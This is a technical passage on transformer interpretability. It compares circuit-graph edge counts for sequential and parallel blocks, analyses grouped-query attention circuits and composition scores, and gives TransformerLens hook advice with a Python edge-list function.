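For the shape of GPT-2 small, $S = 870$.

| Edges into | Sequential | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| heads (query, key and value) | 31,320 | 31,320 |
| MLPs | 1,014 | 870 |
| logits | 157 | 157 |
| **Total** | 32,491 | 32,347 |

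The sequential total matches the figure that Hanna and colleagues published for GPT-2 small. This match is a check on the same-layer term, because the total would be different without it. Bhaskar and colleagues report 3.88 million edges for CodeLlama-13B, which has 40 layers of 40 heads. Their count is a weaker check because the sequential formula gives 3,877,661 and the parallel one 3,876,061, which both round to 3.88 million.

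The parallel design removes only 0.4% of all edges, but 15% of the edges from heads to MLPs (144 out of 936). Earlier MLPs lose a larger share of their incoming edges. The MLP in layer 0 goes from 13 incoming edges to one, while the MLP in layer 11 goes from 156 to 144.

Bhaskar and colleagues found circuits in CodeLlama-13B that matched the full model on a task with logical expressions while using about 0.04% of its edges. The model's 1,600 same-layer edges, which a parallel version would lack, are also 0.04% of the total, so there are about as many of them as there are edges in an entire circuit.

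An analyst who reuses software written for GPT-2 should check its edge list for edges from attention heads to the MLP in the same layer, which a parallel block does not have. Hanna and colleagues give each node an edge to every node downstream of it. This rule also works for parallel models, provided that the MLP in a head's own layer does not count as downstream. If the list includes the same-layer edges, edge attribution patching will still give them scores, because both factors in its formula can be computed whether or not the head feeds that MLP.

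Other conventions give very different totals. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) treats each component as a separate node at every token position. On one set of IOI prompts, this gives GPT-2 small about 593,000 edges on average and Llama-3-8B 25.7 million. Since an MLP never mixes positions, GPT-2 small would have 144 same-layer edges per prompt token. Sharing keys and values also changes the count by reducing the number of separate key and value inputs.

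### Three exact consequences

Some effects of the missing edges follow from the design alone, so an analyst can rely on them before running any experiment.

**With rotary position embeddings, the layer-0 MLP is a lookup table.** Its input $x^0$ is the current token's embedding, which contains no information about position or other tokens, so an analyst can run each vocabulary entry through the MLP once and store the results.

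Graef (2024) proposed this in *Transformer tricks* to speed up text generation in models such as GPT-J, Pythia and PaLM. The stored table also includes the first layer's queries, keys and values. When Pythia-6.9B generates a single text, it reads 16,384 stored numbers per token instead of 184.5 million weights. The overall saving is at most about 3% in a model with 32 layers. Mistral-7B has rotary positions but sequential blocks, so Graef could precompute its first queries, keys and values but not its first MLP. None of this works in GPT-2, because the model adds a position vector to the embedding before layer 0.

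The table is worth more to an analyst than to an engineer. For a parallel model with a single layer, it makes the path expansion exact even though the model has an MLP. With $t_i$ for the token at position $i$, written as a vector with a single 1, the logits are

$$W_U\big(W_E t_i + M(W_E t_i)\big) + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_j$$

The MLP changes only the first term, which still depends only on the current token. The norm before layer 0 rescales each token's embedding by an amount fixed for that token, so it changes the numbers in this expression but not its structure. Only the final norm still complicates the expression. In a deeper model, the same argument applies to the direct path from the layer-0 MLP to the logits, so that path can capture only which tokens tend to follow the current one.

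This also predicts the result of some patching experiments. Take two IOI prompts of equal length with different names that both end in "to". In a parallel model with rotary positions, the layer-0 MLP has the same output at "to" in both prompts, so patching that output from one prompt into the other has no effect. In GPT-2 small the two outputs can differ, because the layer-0 heads have already moved information about the names to that position.

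**In a parallel model, heads in the last layer reach the logits only directly.** In GPT-2 small, a head in layer 11 has two routes to the logits, one straight to the unembedding and one through MLP 11. Wang and colleagues count both as the head's direct effect, because their direct paths may pass through MLPs. A parallel model has only the straight route, so for the last layer it makes no difference whether the direct effect includes paths through MLPs. Multiplying the head's output by $W_U$ gives its whole effect, except that removing the head also slightly changes the divisor in the final norm. For heads in earlier layers, the choice can still matter because later MLPs receive those heads' output.

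In parallel blocks, attention followed by an MLP takes at least two layers, rather than one as in sequential blocks. An MLP followed by attention, two heads in a row, and two MLPs in a row each take two layers in both designs.

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) examined prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 41. One of its tests changes two paths at once. Both run from the attention in layer 10 through MLP 10 to the logits, but the second also passes through MLP 11 after MLP 10. A parallel model of the same depth has neither path. Its layer-10 heads could still affect the logits through MLP 11, but if the computation needed two MLPs after attention, the attention would have to happen by layer 9.

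The disadvantage grows when a mechanism alternates between attention and MLPs. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small sequential transformers on sequences in which each element was one of ten states. Each sequence came from one of a fixed set of random processes, in which the next state depended only on the current one. When there were few processes, the model learned to recognise which one had produced a sequence and recall its transition probabilities.

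To trace the circuit, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal on one edge at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed. The first attention layer attends to the previous state, and the first MLP encodes the resulting pair. The second attention layer pools this information over the sequence, and the second MLP decodes it into a prediction. The sequential model fits these four steps into two layers, while a parallel model would need four layers to run them in the same order.

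That is a minimum for this mechanism, and the task might have other solutions. In the same study, when there were many processes, the model developed an induction head whose queries, keys and values came mainly through the first MLP. Gibson and colleagues note that an induction head does not need this MLP. A two-layer parallel model could not copy the circuit as they traced it, because it has no route from the first attention layer to the first MLP, but it could link the two attention layers directly.

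### Fitting one design inside the other

Every edge in a parallel model also exists in a sequential model with the same number of layers and heads, so any path found in Pythia would also be possible in a sequential model of the same shape.

The graph doesn't show that the sequential model can compute everything the parallel one can. A sequential MLP always receives $x + A(x)$. To behave like a parallel MLP, its output must not depend on $A(x)$, which requires its first weight matrix to map everything the heads write to zero. In GPT-2 small, the 12 heads of a layer can together write in as many directions as the stream has dimensions, so this would seriously restrict what the heads or the MLP can do. Even with such a weight matrix, the MLP's input would still depend on the attention output through the norm's divisor. A wider sequential model could reserve dimensions for the heads' output that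 the MLP doesn't read, but the extra width would require more parameters and computation.

In the other direction there is an exact construction. Give the parallel model twice as many layers, and spread each sequential layer over two of them:

1. In layer $2l$, use the heads of sequential layer $l$, and set the MLP's output weights and bias to zero.
2. In layer $2l+1$, use the MLP of sequential layer $l$, and set the heads' output weights and biases to zero.

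The stream then develops as

$$x^{2l+1} = x^{2l} + A^l(x^{2l}), \qquad x^{2l+2} = x^{2l+1} + M^l(x^{2l+1})$$

which is the sequential computation, step for step. It remains exact with normalisation, even if each parallel layer has only one norm, because only one of the layer's two parts is in use. GPT-2 small would become a parallel model with 24 layers, in which 144 heads and 12 MLPs do nothing.

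A parallel model needs at least $2L$ layers to contain the whole sequential graph, because the longest sequential path has $2L$ components and each parallel layer can supply only one. A shallower parallel model may still implement some functions using different steps.

A parallel model of twice the depth can compute anything a sequential model can, though training might not find the weights to do so. At equal depth, the parallel model has less room for chains that alternate between attention and MLPs, so such a chain may have to start earlier or take another form.

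*First Attentions Last* provides some evidence on what training finds. In one experiment, cutting all the connections from attention to the MLP in the same layer made a trained GPT-2 model's predictions much worse, though removing attention altogether made them worse still. A second experiment compared models with 774 million parameters and 36 layers, trained from scratch. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 17.75 for the sequential model and 17.80 for the parallel one.

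A model trained with same-layer edges relies on them, so cutting them does damage, whereas a model trained without them learns to do almost as well by other means. The parallel model averaged 45.9 on eight language-understanding tasks, against 48.5 for the sequential one, and did worse on five of the eight. The developers also report that removing the edges does less harm in deeper models, as one would expect if extra layers give a model other places to run an MLP on what attention has gathered.

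### Whether the number of paths matters

The doubling construction gives a reason to distrust raw path counts. The 24-layer parallel copy of GPT-2 small computes the same function as the original, but it has $14^{24}$ paths, or about $3 \times 10^{27}$, compared with $9.5 \times 10^{16}$ in the original. Almost all the extra paths run through components that output zero.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) reached a similar conclusion through experiments on image classifiers in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. They studied residual networks, in which each module adds its output to a running sum, as transformer components do. A path can go through or around each of the $n$ modules, so there are $2^n$ paths, and removing one module halves that number. In a network with 54 modules, removing one usually had no noticeable effect on accuracy, whereas removing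 any layer from an older design with only one path reduced accuracy to chance. Removing ten modules left fewer than one path in a thousand, but the network still classified about 80% of images correctly.

Veit and colleagues then sampled paths of each length and measured how much gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust weights, travelled back along them. The amount fell roughly exponentially with length. More than 95% of all paths passed through 19 to 35 modules, but most of the gradient came from paths through about 5 to 17 modules, which made up less than 1% of the total. According to *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016), a network trained using only these shorter paths performs about as well as one that uses them all. The same paper places several residual functions side by side in a block, much as a parallel transformer layer does with attention and the MLP.

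If transformers behave similarly, the parallel design mainly removes paths that contributed little. The results for the 774-million-parameter models are consistent with this. With 20 heads per layer, as in GPT-2 at that size, the sequential version has about 13 billion times as many paths as the parallel one, yet their perplexities differ by 0.3%.

The same experiments included a third model, the design that gives *First Attentions Last* its name. Every MLP in it receives a normalised copy of the first layer's attention output in addition to the normalised stream. The stream already contains that output from layer 1 onwards, so the only new connections are in layer 0, where the design restores the same-layer edges. This model reached a perplexity of 17.55, better than the sequential model, which has far more paths. The strength of the useful signal an MLP receives seems to matter more than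 the number of paths leading to it.

There is less evidence about paths in trained transformers. Elhage and colleagues measured how much paths of each length contribute in a two-layer attention-only model. They ran the model repeatedly with fixed attention patterns, replacing what each head adds to the stream with zeros in the first run and with its saved output from the previous run after that. Each further run admitted paths through one more head. Paths through two heads reduced the prediction error only slightly. But fixing the patterns excludes query and key composition from the measurement, and induction depends on key composition. Elhage and colleagues also expected paths through several heads to matter more in larger models.

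Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied GPT-2 small on prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 30-", where the model should continue with a plausible upper limit. Keeping the paths through 8 of the 144 heads, plus the paths that use no head, recovered 98.0% of the loss. They warn that such a result shows which paths are enough and can miss others that do the same job.

The parallel design removes some short paths, though. In a model shaped like GPT-2 small, it removes 144 of the 11,298 two-component paths, each running from a head to the MLP in its own layer and then to the logits. Twelve of these make up the path from attention in layer 10 through MLP 10 in the greater-than study. No path that combines attention with an MLP is shorter, so a general finding that short paths matter most gives no reason to dismiss it. Measurements are needed to determine whether the circuits that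 form in Pythia and GPT-J use later MLPs to make up for such losses.

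## Writing the circuits of heads that share keys and values

A parallel block removes connections between components. Sharing keys and values removes none, but it ties together the weights of heads that would otherwise be independent. The two circuits of query head $h$, whose key-value head is $g(h)$, are

$$W_{QK}^h = (W_Q^h)^\top W_K^{g(h)}, \qquad W_{OV}^h = W_O^h W_V^{g(h)}$$

Each query head still has its own QK and OV circuits. The shared key or value matrix is on the right of each product, where it acts on the attended token, so all heads in a group get the same keys and values from earlier tokens.

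### Several heads, one value matrix

For a model with one layer of attention and no MLP, the path expansion becomes

$$T = \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_{h=1}^{H} A^h \otimes \big(W_U W_O^h W_V^{g(h)} W_E\big)$$

This has $H$ terms for the heads, as in MHA. Within a group, though, the terms have a common factor:

$$\sum_{h \in g} A^h \otimes W_O^h W_V^g = \Big(\sum_{h \in g} A^h \otimes W_O^h\Big)\big(\text{Id} \otimes W_V^g\big)$$

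The model computes the group's values once. Each head then mixes them across positions with its own attention pattern and writes the result to the residual stream through its own output matrix.

An analyst can't merge the heads of a group into one, because their attention patterns differ. If two of them had the same pattern $A$, their terms would sum to $A \otimes (W_O^1 + W_O^2)W_V^g$, which has the form of a single head. A second head is therefore useful to a group only if it attends differently from the first. In MHA, two heads with the same pattern can still copy different information, because $W_O^1 W_V^1 + W_O^2 W_V^2$ can have rank up to $2d_\text{head}$.

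### What a layer can read from a token

One head in a group can attend to "Mary" while another attends to "John", but both heads read their values from the same subspace of the residual stream, the span of the rows of $W_V^g$. A layer has $G$ such matrices, so its values depend on at most $G d_\text{head}$ dimensions of the stream.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the values read at most $2 \times 128 = 256$ of the stream's 1,536 directions. The other 1,280 affect the values only through the norm's divisor. The queries can read all 1,536 directions, and the output matrices can write to all of them. Whenever $H d_\text{head} = d_\text{model}$, as here, the values read at most $1/r$ of the stream's directions.

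The same limit applies to the keys. In each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, later positions can therefore obtain at most 512 numbers from a token, 256 from its keys and 256 from its values, however many of the 12 heads attend to it. With MHA at the same width, they could obtain 3,072. A layer may also read directions that other layers do not.

Suppose an analyst has found a direction $u$ that represents some feature, such as the gender of a name. To test whether a layer's values depend on $u$, the analyst stacks the layer's value matrices, with the norm's weights folded in, and computes the fraction of $u$'s squared length that lies in their row space. For a random direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the expected fraction is one sixth. If the fraction is zero, the layer's heads can't copy the feature from one token to another, but the feature could still affect where they attend through their keys.

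Shared keys also change what an earlier head can do. If it writes $o_j$ at token $j$, the group's key there changes by $W_K^g o_j$, and the score of each head in the group changes by

$$\Delta s_{ij}^h = \frac{(W_Q^h x_i)^\top W_K^g\, o_j}{\sqrt{d_\text{head}}}$$

Heads that share keys differ in their attention scores only because their queries differ. A write that changes the shared key can raise one head's score, lower another's, and leave a third's unchanged if the third head's query is orthogonal to the change. A previous-token head that writes into a group's key subspace makes its information available to all $r$ heads in the group, but only those with suitable queries can use it for induction.

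### A worked example

Take a stream with five entries and one key-value head of two dimensions, shared by two query heads. The key matrix picks out entries 1 and 2 of the stream, and the value matrix picks out entries 3 and 4. Normalisation and rotary positions are left out, and both heads attend only to two earlier tokens, $a$ and $b$:

| | Token $a$ | Token $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stream | (1, 0, 4, 0, 6) | (0, 1, 0, 4, 6) |
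| Shared key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Shared value | (4, 0) | (0, 4) |

Let the queries be $q^1 = (\ln 3, 0)$ and $q^2 = (0, \ln 3)$, already divided by $\sqrt{d_\text{head}}$. Head 1 has scores of $\ln 3$ and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 3/4 on $a$ and 1/4 on $b$. Head 2 has the reverse. The weighted sums of the values are

$$\tfrac34(4,0) + \tfrac14(0,4) = (3,1), \qquad \tfrac14(4,0) + \tfrac34(0,4) = (1,3)$$

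The heads can write these results to different places. If $W_O^1$ writes to entries 1 and 2 and $W_O^2$ to entries 4 and 5, the outputs are (3, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 3). Neither head can read the fifth entry of an earlier token, so changing it from 6 to 100 would not affect either output.

Suppose a head in an earlier layer adds (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) to the stream at $b$. The shared key at $b$ becomes (1, 2), and the shared value there stays the same. Head 1's weight on $b$ rises from 25% to 50%, and head 2's rises from 75% to 90%. If the earlier head had added (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) instead, head 1's weight on $b$ would have risen by the same amount, and head 2's would not have changed.

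### A basis shared by the group

The coordinates of a query vector have no meaning on their own. In MHA, multiplying a head's query matrix by any invertible matrix $B$ makes no difference to the model if the key matrix compensates:

$$W_Q^h \to B\,W_Q^h, \qquad W_K^h \to B^{-\top} W_K^h$$

The two changes cancel in $W_{QK}^h$. Each head can have a different $B$, so the fifth coordinate of one head's queries has no relation to the fifth coordinate of another's.

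The heads in a GQA group share one key matrix, so they must all use the same $B$. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, counts the degrees of freedom that this removes. Each layer of Llama 2 70B has 64 query heads of 128 dimensions. With MHA, the layer's query and key matrices would have $64 \times 128^2 = 1{,}048{,}576$ degrees of freedom that don't affect the output. With the model's eight key-value heads, they have 131,072.

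Query vectors within a group are therefore directly comparable, unlike those in MHA. If two heads in a group have equal queries at some position, they have the same attention pattern there, so copying one head's query into the other would give the second head the first head's pattern. In MHA, the same operation would combine a query and keys whose coordinates are unrelated.

Angles need more care. In the worked example, the two queries are at right angles. Take

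$$B = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The queries become $(\ln 3, 0)$ and $(\ln 3, \ln 3)$, and the keys become $(1, -1)$ and $(0, 1)$. All four scores are unchanged, but the angle between the queries is now 45 degrees. A change of basis preserves linear relations, such as one query being twice another, but generally changes cosine similarities.

Comparing the vectors $(W_K^g)^\top q$ instead avoids this problem. Each vector is the direction in the residual stream to which the head's score responds most strongly, and it does not depend on $B$. These vectors can also be compared between groups, and between heads in MHA.

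The basis of a trained model is less arbitrary than the algebra allows. Bento and Seabra (2026) point out in *GaugeQuant* that weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, is unaffected by rotating the basis but changes when the basis is stretched. Rotations preserve angles, so cosine similarities between a group's queries probably carry some information even without the correction.

The same freedom exists between values and outputs. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms that each head's OV circuit stays the same if $W_V^g$ is replaced with $B\,W_V^g$ and $W_O^h$ with $W_O^h B^{-1}$ for every head in the group. Columns with the same index in two of the group's output matrices therefore multiply the same coordinate of the value, which is not true in MHA.

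### Rotary positions and biases

Models with rotary positions rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their position. The score then contains a rotation matrix $R$ for the distance between the two tokens:

$$s_{ij}^h = \frac{x_i^\top (W_Q^h)^\top R_{i-j}\, W_K^{g(h)} x_j}{\sqrt{d_\text{head}}}$$

Each head now has a separate QK circuit for each distance, and $W_{QK}^h$ is the circuit at distance zero. The matrix $R_{i-j}$ divides the head's dimensions into pairs and rotates each pair at its own frequency. A change of basis $B$ is harmless only if it leaves the circuit at every distance unchanged, so $B$ can only rotate each pair and rescale it by a single factor.

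By Morrow's count, this reduces the freedom from $G d_\text{head}^2$ to $G d_\text{head}$, or from 131,072 to 1,024 for Llama 2 70B. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that, for MHA with rotary positions, the only other freedoms are reordering the heads and choosing any basis for the values, which the model does not rotate.

Within each pair of dimensions, the angle between two queries in the same group and the ratio of their lengths are now fixed properties of the model. The worked example has only one pair, so with rotary positions the change from 90 to 45 degrees would be impossible. In a real head with 64 pairs, each pair can still have its own scale, so the overall cosine similarity is not completely fixed.

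These results assume that all pairs have different frequencies. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) notes that pairs with the same frequency can also mix with each other. Pythia, for instance, rotates only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so the other three quarters can still mix freely with each other.

An analyst also has to decide which distance to use. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures how much a head's QK circuit varies with distance:

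$$\rho^h = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{\Delta \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{\lVert (W_Q^h)^\top (R_\Delta - \text{Id})\, W_K^{g(h)} \rVert^2}{\lVert W_{QK}^h \rVert^2}, \qquad \mathcal{D} = \{1, 2, 4, 8, \dots\}$$

In four models, heads with a lower $\rho$ tended to be stronger induction heads, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. In one of these models, Mistral-7B, which uses GQA, the ten strongest induction heads were all in the lowest 30% of heads by $\rho$. The circuit at distance zero is a reasonable summary of heads like these, but for a previous-token head, the relevant circuit is at distance one.

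Qwen2.5 models also add a bias to every query, key and value. Morrow shows that without rotary positions a key bias has no effect, because it shifts all of a query's scores equally and the softmax cancels the shift. With rotary positions, the shift depends on distance, so it does not cancel. The heads in a group share one key bias, but it changes their attention to near and distant tokens differently because each head has its own queries. Because attention weights sum to one, the value bias makes each head add the constant $W_O^h b_V^{g(h)}$ regardless of where it attends.

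### Counting edges

With separate query, key and value inputs, as in the edge counts so far, every component in an earlier layer has $3H$ edges into a layer's heads. If the heads in a group share one key input and one value input, it has $H + 2G$. With $S$ as before for the number of sources summed over all layers, the totals for a sequential model are

$$E_\text{separate} = (3H + 1)\,S + C, \qquad E_\text{shared} = (H + 2G + 1)\,S + C$$

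where $C = 1 + L(H+1) + LH$ covers the edges into the logits and the same-layer edges. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 24 layers, 14 query heads and 2 key-value heads, so $S = 4{,}164$ and $C = 697$:

$$43 \times 4{,}164 + 697 = 179{,}749, \qquad 19 \times 4{,}164 + 697 = 79{,}813$$

The same calculation for other models gives the following table. Falcon-7B has parallel blocks, so its $C$ lacks the last term.

| Model | $L$ | $H$ | $G$ | Separate inputs | Shared inputs | Shared as a share of separate |
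|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 12 | 32,491 | 32,491 | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 8 | 4 | 74,218 | 50,610 | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 14 | 2 | 179,749 | 79,813 | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 32 | 8 | 386,713 | 195,865 | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 8 | 1,592,881 | 805,681 | 51% |
| Falcon-7B | 32 | 71 | 1 | 7,651,521 | 2,647,361 | 35% |

The choice of convention affects much of the field's standard benchmark, MIB. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), MIB uses GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and all of these except GPT-2 small use GQA.

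Published work often gives each head separate key and value inputs without saying so. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) reports 386,713 edges for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which is exactly the count with separate inputs. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* likewise draws three edges from each earlier component to every head of Llama-3-8B.

This matters when researchers report a circuit's size as a percentage. Wu and Barez found that circuits with 1.3% of the edges, or about 5,000, recovered an average of about 60% of the model's performance on a multiple-choice question. In the graph with shared inputs, the same circuit would make up at most 2.6% of the edges, and less if several of its edges lead to copies of the same key or value. To compare fairly with GPT-2 small, the analyst has to use one convention for both models and merge the copies before counting. Merging them for the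 count doesn't determine whether it makes sense to patch them separately.

Sharing inputs does not change the number of paths. Suppose an earlier head writes to a key-value head shared by four query heads. Separate inputs give four edges, one to each query head. A shared input gives one edge, but the route branches after it to the same four query heads, each with its own output matrix. Both cases have four paths through the layer's values, and the same holds for its keys. The path formulas for sequential and parallel models therefore hold for any $G$.

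In multi-query attention, the limiting case with $G = 1$, all the heads' terms in a layer factor through one value matrix, and all the layer's queries share one basis. In Falcon-7B, the values of a layer read at most 64 of 4,544 directions, about 1.4%, though its 71 heads can together write to all 4,544. Each earlier component has 73 edges into a layer's heads, instead of the 213 it would have with separate keys and values. As the number of heads grows, this ratio approaches one third, because nearly all the remaining edges lead to queries.

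### Composition scores and weight comparisons

Sharing also affects composition scores, which estimate how strongly heads are linked from their weights alone. The table gives the matrix product in each score for an earlier head $h_1$ and a later head $h_2$, with key-value heads $g_1$ and $g_2$. The last column gives the number of distinct linking factors between two layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Composition | Product inside the norm | Linking factor | Distinct factors |
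|---|---|---|---|
| Query | $(W_K^{g_2})^\top W_Q^{h_2} W_O^{h_1} W_V^{g_1}$ | $W_Q^{h_2} W_O^{h_1}$ | 1,024 |
| Key | $(W_Q^{h_2})^\top W_K^{g_2} W_O^{h_1} W_V^{g_1}$ | $W_K^{g_2} W_O^{h_1}$ | 256 |
| Value | $W_O^{h_2} W_V^{g_2} W_O^{h_1} W_V^{g_1}$ | $W_V^{g_2} W_O^{h_1}$ | 256 |

For key and value composition, the four heads in a target group have the same linking factor. Their scores differ only because each head's $W_Q^{h_2}$ or $W_O^{h_2}$ weights the shared dimensions differently.

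In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how much sharing keys and values affects composition scores in Llama 3.1 8B. For each head in a layer, they listed its composition scores with every head in an earlier layer, then compared these lists across the later layer's heads. Between heads that share keys and values, the average cosine similarity was 0.997 for key composition and 0.995 for value composition. Between heads in different groups, it was still about 0.96 and 0.94.

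For query composition, the similarity was 0.981 within groups and 0.958 between them. Li and colleagues regard this result as more than a consequence of the design, but part of it may follow from the design because the shared key matrix also appears in the query-composition product.

Li and colleagues also give a cheaper way to compute the scores. For key composition, in the notation used here, it is

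$$\lVert (W_Q^{h_2})^\top M\, W_V^{g_1} \rVert^2 = \text{tr}\Big(M^\top \big(W_Q^{h_2} W_Q^{h_2\top}\big)\, M\, \big(W_V^{g_1} W_V^{g_1\top}\big)\Big), \qquad M = W_K^{g_2} W_O^{h_1}$$

Each remaining matrix is $d_\text{head} \times d_\text{head}$, which reduces peak memory for Llama 3.1 8B about a thousandfold. With GQA, an analyst can compute $M$ once per target group and change only the query term.

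The order of the factors matters because moving the last matrix to the front preserves the trace of the product but not its norm. Elhage and colleagues made this mistake in the software behind one of their diagrams. The corrected diagram showed more composition, including links to two of the induction heads from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

Other measures compare subspaces instead of products. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, argue that composition scores depend too much on the few directions with the largest weights. They instead sum the squared cosines of the angles between two subspaces, such as the one $h_1$ writes to and the one $h_2$'s keys read. The result ranges from 0 to $d_\text{head}$ and does not depend on the basis chosen within a head. With GQA, this key comparison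 gives the same result for every $h_2$ in a group, because the only weights it uses from $h_2$ are the shared key matrix.

In Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, seven query heads share each key-value head. Yamagiwa and colleagues found hub heads in GPT-2 small by looking for heads that were often the best match for earlier heads, but they omitted this analysis for Qwen because repeating the shared weights produced too many ties. Scoring each key-value head once would remove the ties that come from repetition.

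They tested whether high scores pick out the heads known to take part in the IOI task, measuring success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. In the Qwen model, the subspace measure reached 0.247 for queries, and the composition score reached 0.140. The two measures reached 0.369 and 0.275 for keys, and 0.137 and 0.156 for values. The query result is the easiest to interpret, because a high score for a shared key or value raises the ranking of all seven heads that share it, even if only one of them belongs to the circuit.

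Software can hide the repetition. The code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py* (2026) stores each shared key and value matrix once, but returns one copy per query head when a script reads `W_K` or `W_V`. Comparing these key matrices for all pairs of heads in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B gives 48 identical pairs out of 496. An analyst can instead use the stored matrices, `_W_K` and `_W_V`, and score the keys and values of each group once, so that a list of the 20 strongest links doesn't repeat the same link.

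Comparisons of head activity need a similar precaution. Li and colleagues recorded the length of every head's output at each token of a 50,000-token text sample. The absolute correlation between two heads in the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.360 within groups and 0.176 between groups. When they clustered heads by activity, on average 79.5% of a group's heads fell into the same cluster, against 68.5% when they shuffled the heads within each layer. Some of this similarity may reflect the shared values, since two heads in a group receive the same value vector when they attend to the same token. Before treating such a cluster as a set of heads with a common function, an analyst should check whether it consists mostly of whole groups. A suitable baseline shuffles whole groups, or shuffles heads only within their group, so that the random comparison contains the same repetition as the model.

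## Choosing where to intervene

To ablate or patch a component, an analyst needs a point in the model's code where a script can read and replace an activation. TransformerLens calls these points hooks and names them after the parts of a GPT-2-style model. In a parallel block, one of these names has no corresponding activation. In a model with shared keys and values, the same index can refer to one head at one hook and a group of heads at another.

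TransformerLens has two interfaces, and their activations differ by default. The older, `HookedTransformer`, folds normalisation weights into the neighbouring matrices when it loads a model. The newer, `TransformerBridge`, runs the Hugging Face model with its original weights. According to notes in the library's code, the two make the same predictions, but their activations match only after a call to `enable_compatibility_mode()`. Without that call, an analyst shouldn't record an activation in one interface and patch it into the other.

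### The missing activation in a parallel block

In GPT-2, `hook_resid_mid` gives access to $m^l = x^l + a^l$. In a parallel block, an analyst could still compute this sum from recorded activations, but no component takes it as input, so there is nothing to patch.

For sequential blocks, the newer interface treats `hook_resid_mid` as another name for the input to the layer's second norm. In Pythia that input is $x^l$, so the name would have given analysts the stream from before attention under the label for the stream after it. TransformerLens therefore leaves it out of the class for parallel blocks. The best replacement depends on the purpose of the original script:

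| Purpose | Hook in a parallel block |
|---|---|
| change only what the MLP reads | `hook_mlp_in` |
| change what the layer's attention adds to the stream | `hook_attn_out` |
| change what attention and the MLP both read | `hook_resid_pre` |
| read the stream once attention has written to it | `hook_resid_post`, which also includes the MLP's output |

The measured effect of patching `hook_attn_out` includes the response of the same layer's MLP in GPT-2, but not in a model with parallel blocks.

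Some hooks are off by default. The code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026) raises an error if a script uses `hook_mlp_in` before turning on the matching setting. The same applies to the hooks for the separate query, key and value inputs and for each head's output. The documentation isn't fully consistent. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `hook_resid_mid` as another name for the attention output, which is $a^l$ alone. Comparing activation values is therefore safer than relying on hook names. In Pythia, `hook_mlp_in` should equal `hook_resid_pre` in the same layer if the hook comes before the norm, as it does in compatibility mode.

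Two helper functions also assume sequential blocks. In TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), `accumulated_resid` looks for `hook_resid_mid` when used to get the MLP's input, so on Pythia it stops with an error. The function `decompose_resid`, which splits the stream into the outputs of earlier components, is more dangerous because on Pythia it gives a wrong result without an error. With the option `mlp_input=True`, it adds the same layer's attention output to the list without checking the block type, so the list includes a contribution that the MLP never received. Leaving the option off avoids this.

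### Building the edge list

A circuit-discovery tool needs a list of edges before it can score any. The following Python function builds one for either type of block and any number of key-value heads:

```
def edge_list(L, H, G, parallel):
    sources, edges = ["embed"], []
    for l in range(L):
        heads = [f"head {l}.{h}" for h in range(H)]
        readers = [f"query {l}.{h}" for h in range(H)]
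        readers += [f"key {l}.{g}" for g in range(G)]
        readers += [f"value {l}.{g}" for g in range(G)]
        edges += [(s, t) for s in sources for t in readers]
        mlp_sources = sources if parallel else sources + heads
        edges += [(s, f"mlp {l}") for s in mlp_sources]
        sources = sources + heads + [f"mlp {l}"]
    return edges + [(s, "logits") for s in sources]
```

Only the line that defines `mlp_sources` depends on the block type. For GPT-2 small, the function returns the usual 32,491 edges. Setting `G` equal to `H` gives every query head its own key and value inputs, even if the model shares keys and values between heads.

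*Edge Attribution Patching* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) has public code built on TransformerLens. The library supplies activations and gradients, but a tool built on it has to construct the graph itself, so the edge list can still be wrong. The model's TransformerLens configuration records the block type in `parallel_attn_mlp`, but the tool has to use that entry. The quickest check is to count the edges into the layer-0 MLP. In Pythia 12B there should be one, from the embedding. If there are 41, the tool has built a sequential graph.

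Exact patching may not expose a false edge. Suppose a tool patches the edge from head $u$ to an MLP in the same block by adding the change in the head's output, $z'_u - z_u$, to the MLP's input. In a sequential block, this replaces the head's old contribution with a new one. In a parallel block, the MLP's input doesn't include the head's output, but the added vector still changes what the MLP computes. The tool then reports an effect for a connection that does not exist, and a gradient estimate for the same edge will tend to give a similar result.

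The choice of `G` also affects benchmark scores. Mueller and colleagues evaluate circuits at ten fixed fractions of a model's edges, starting at 0.1%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the 0.1% circuit has about 1,600 edges if each query head has its own key and value inputs, and about 800 if the heads in a group share them.

### The shapes of shared keys and values

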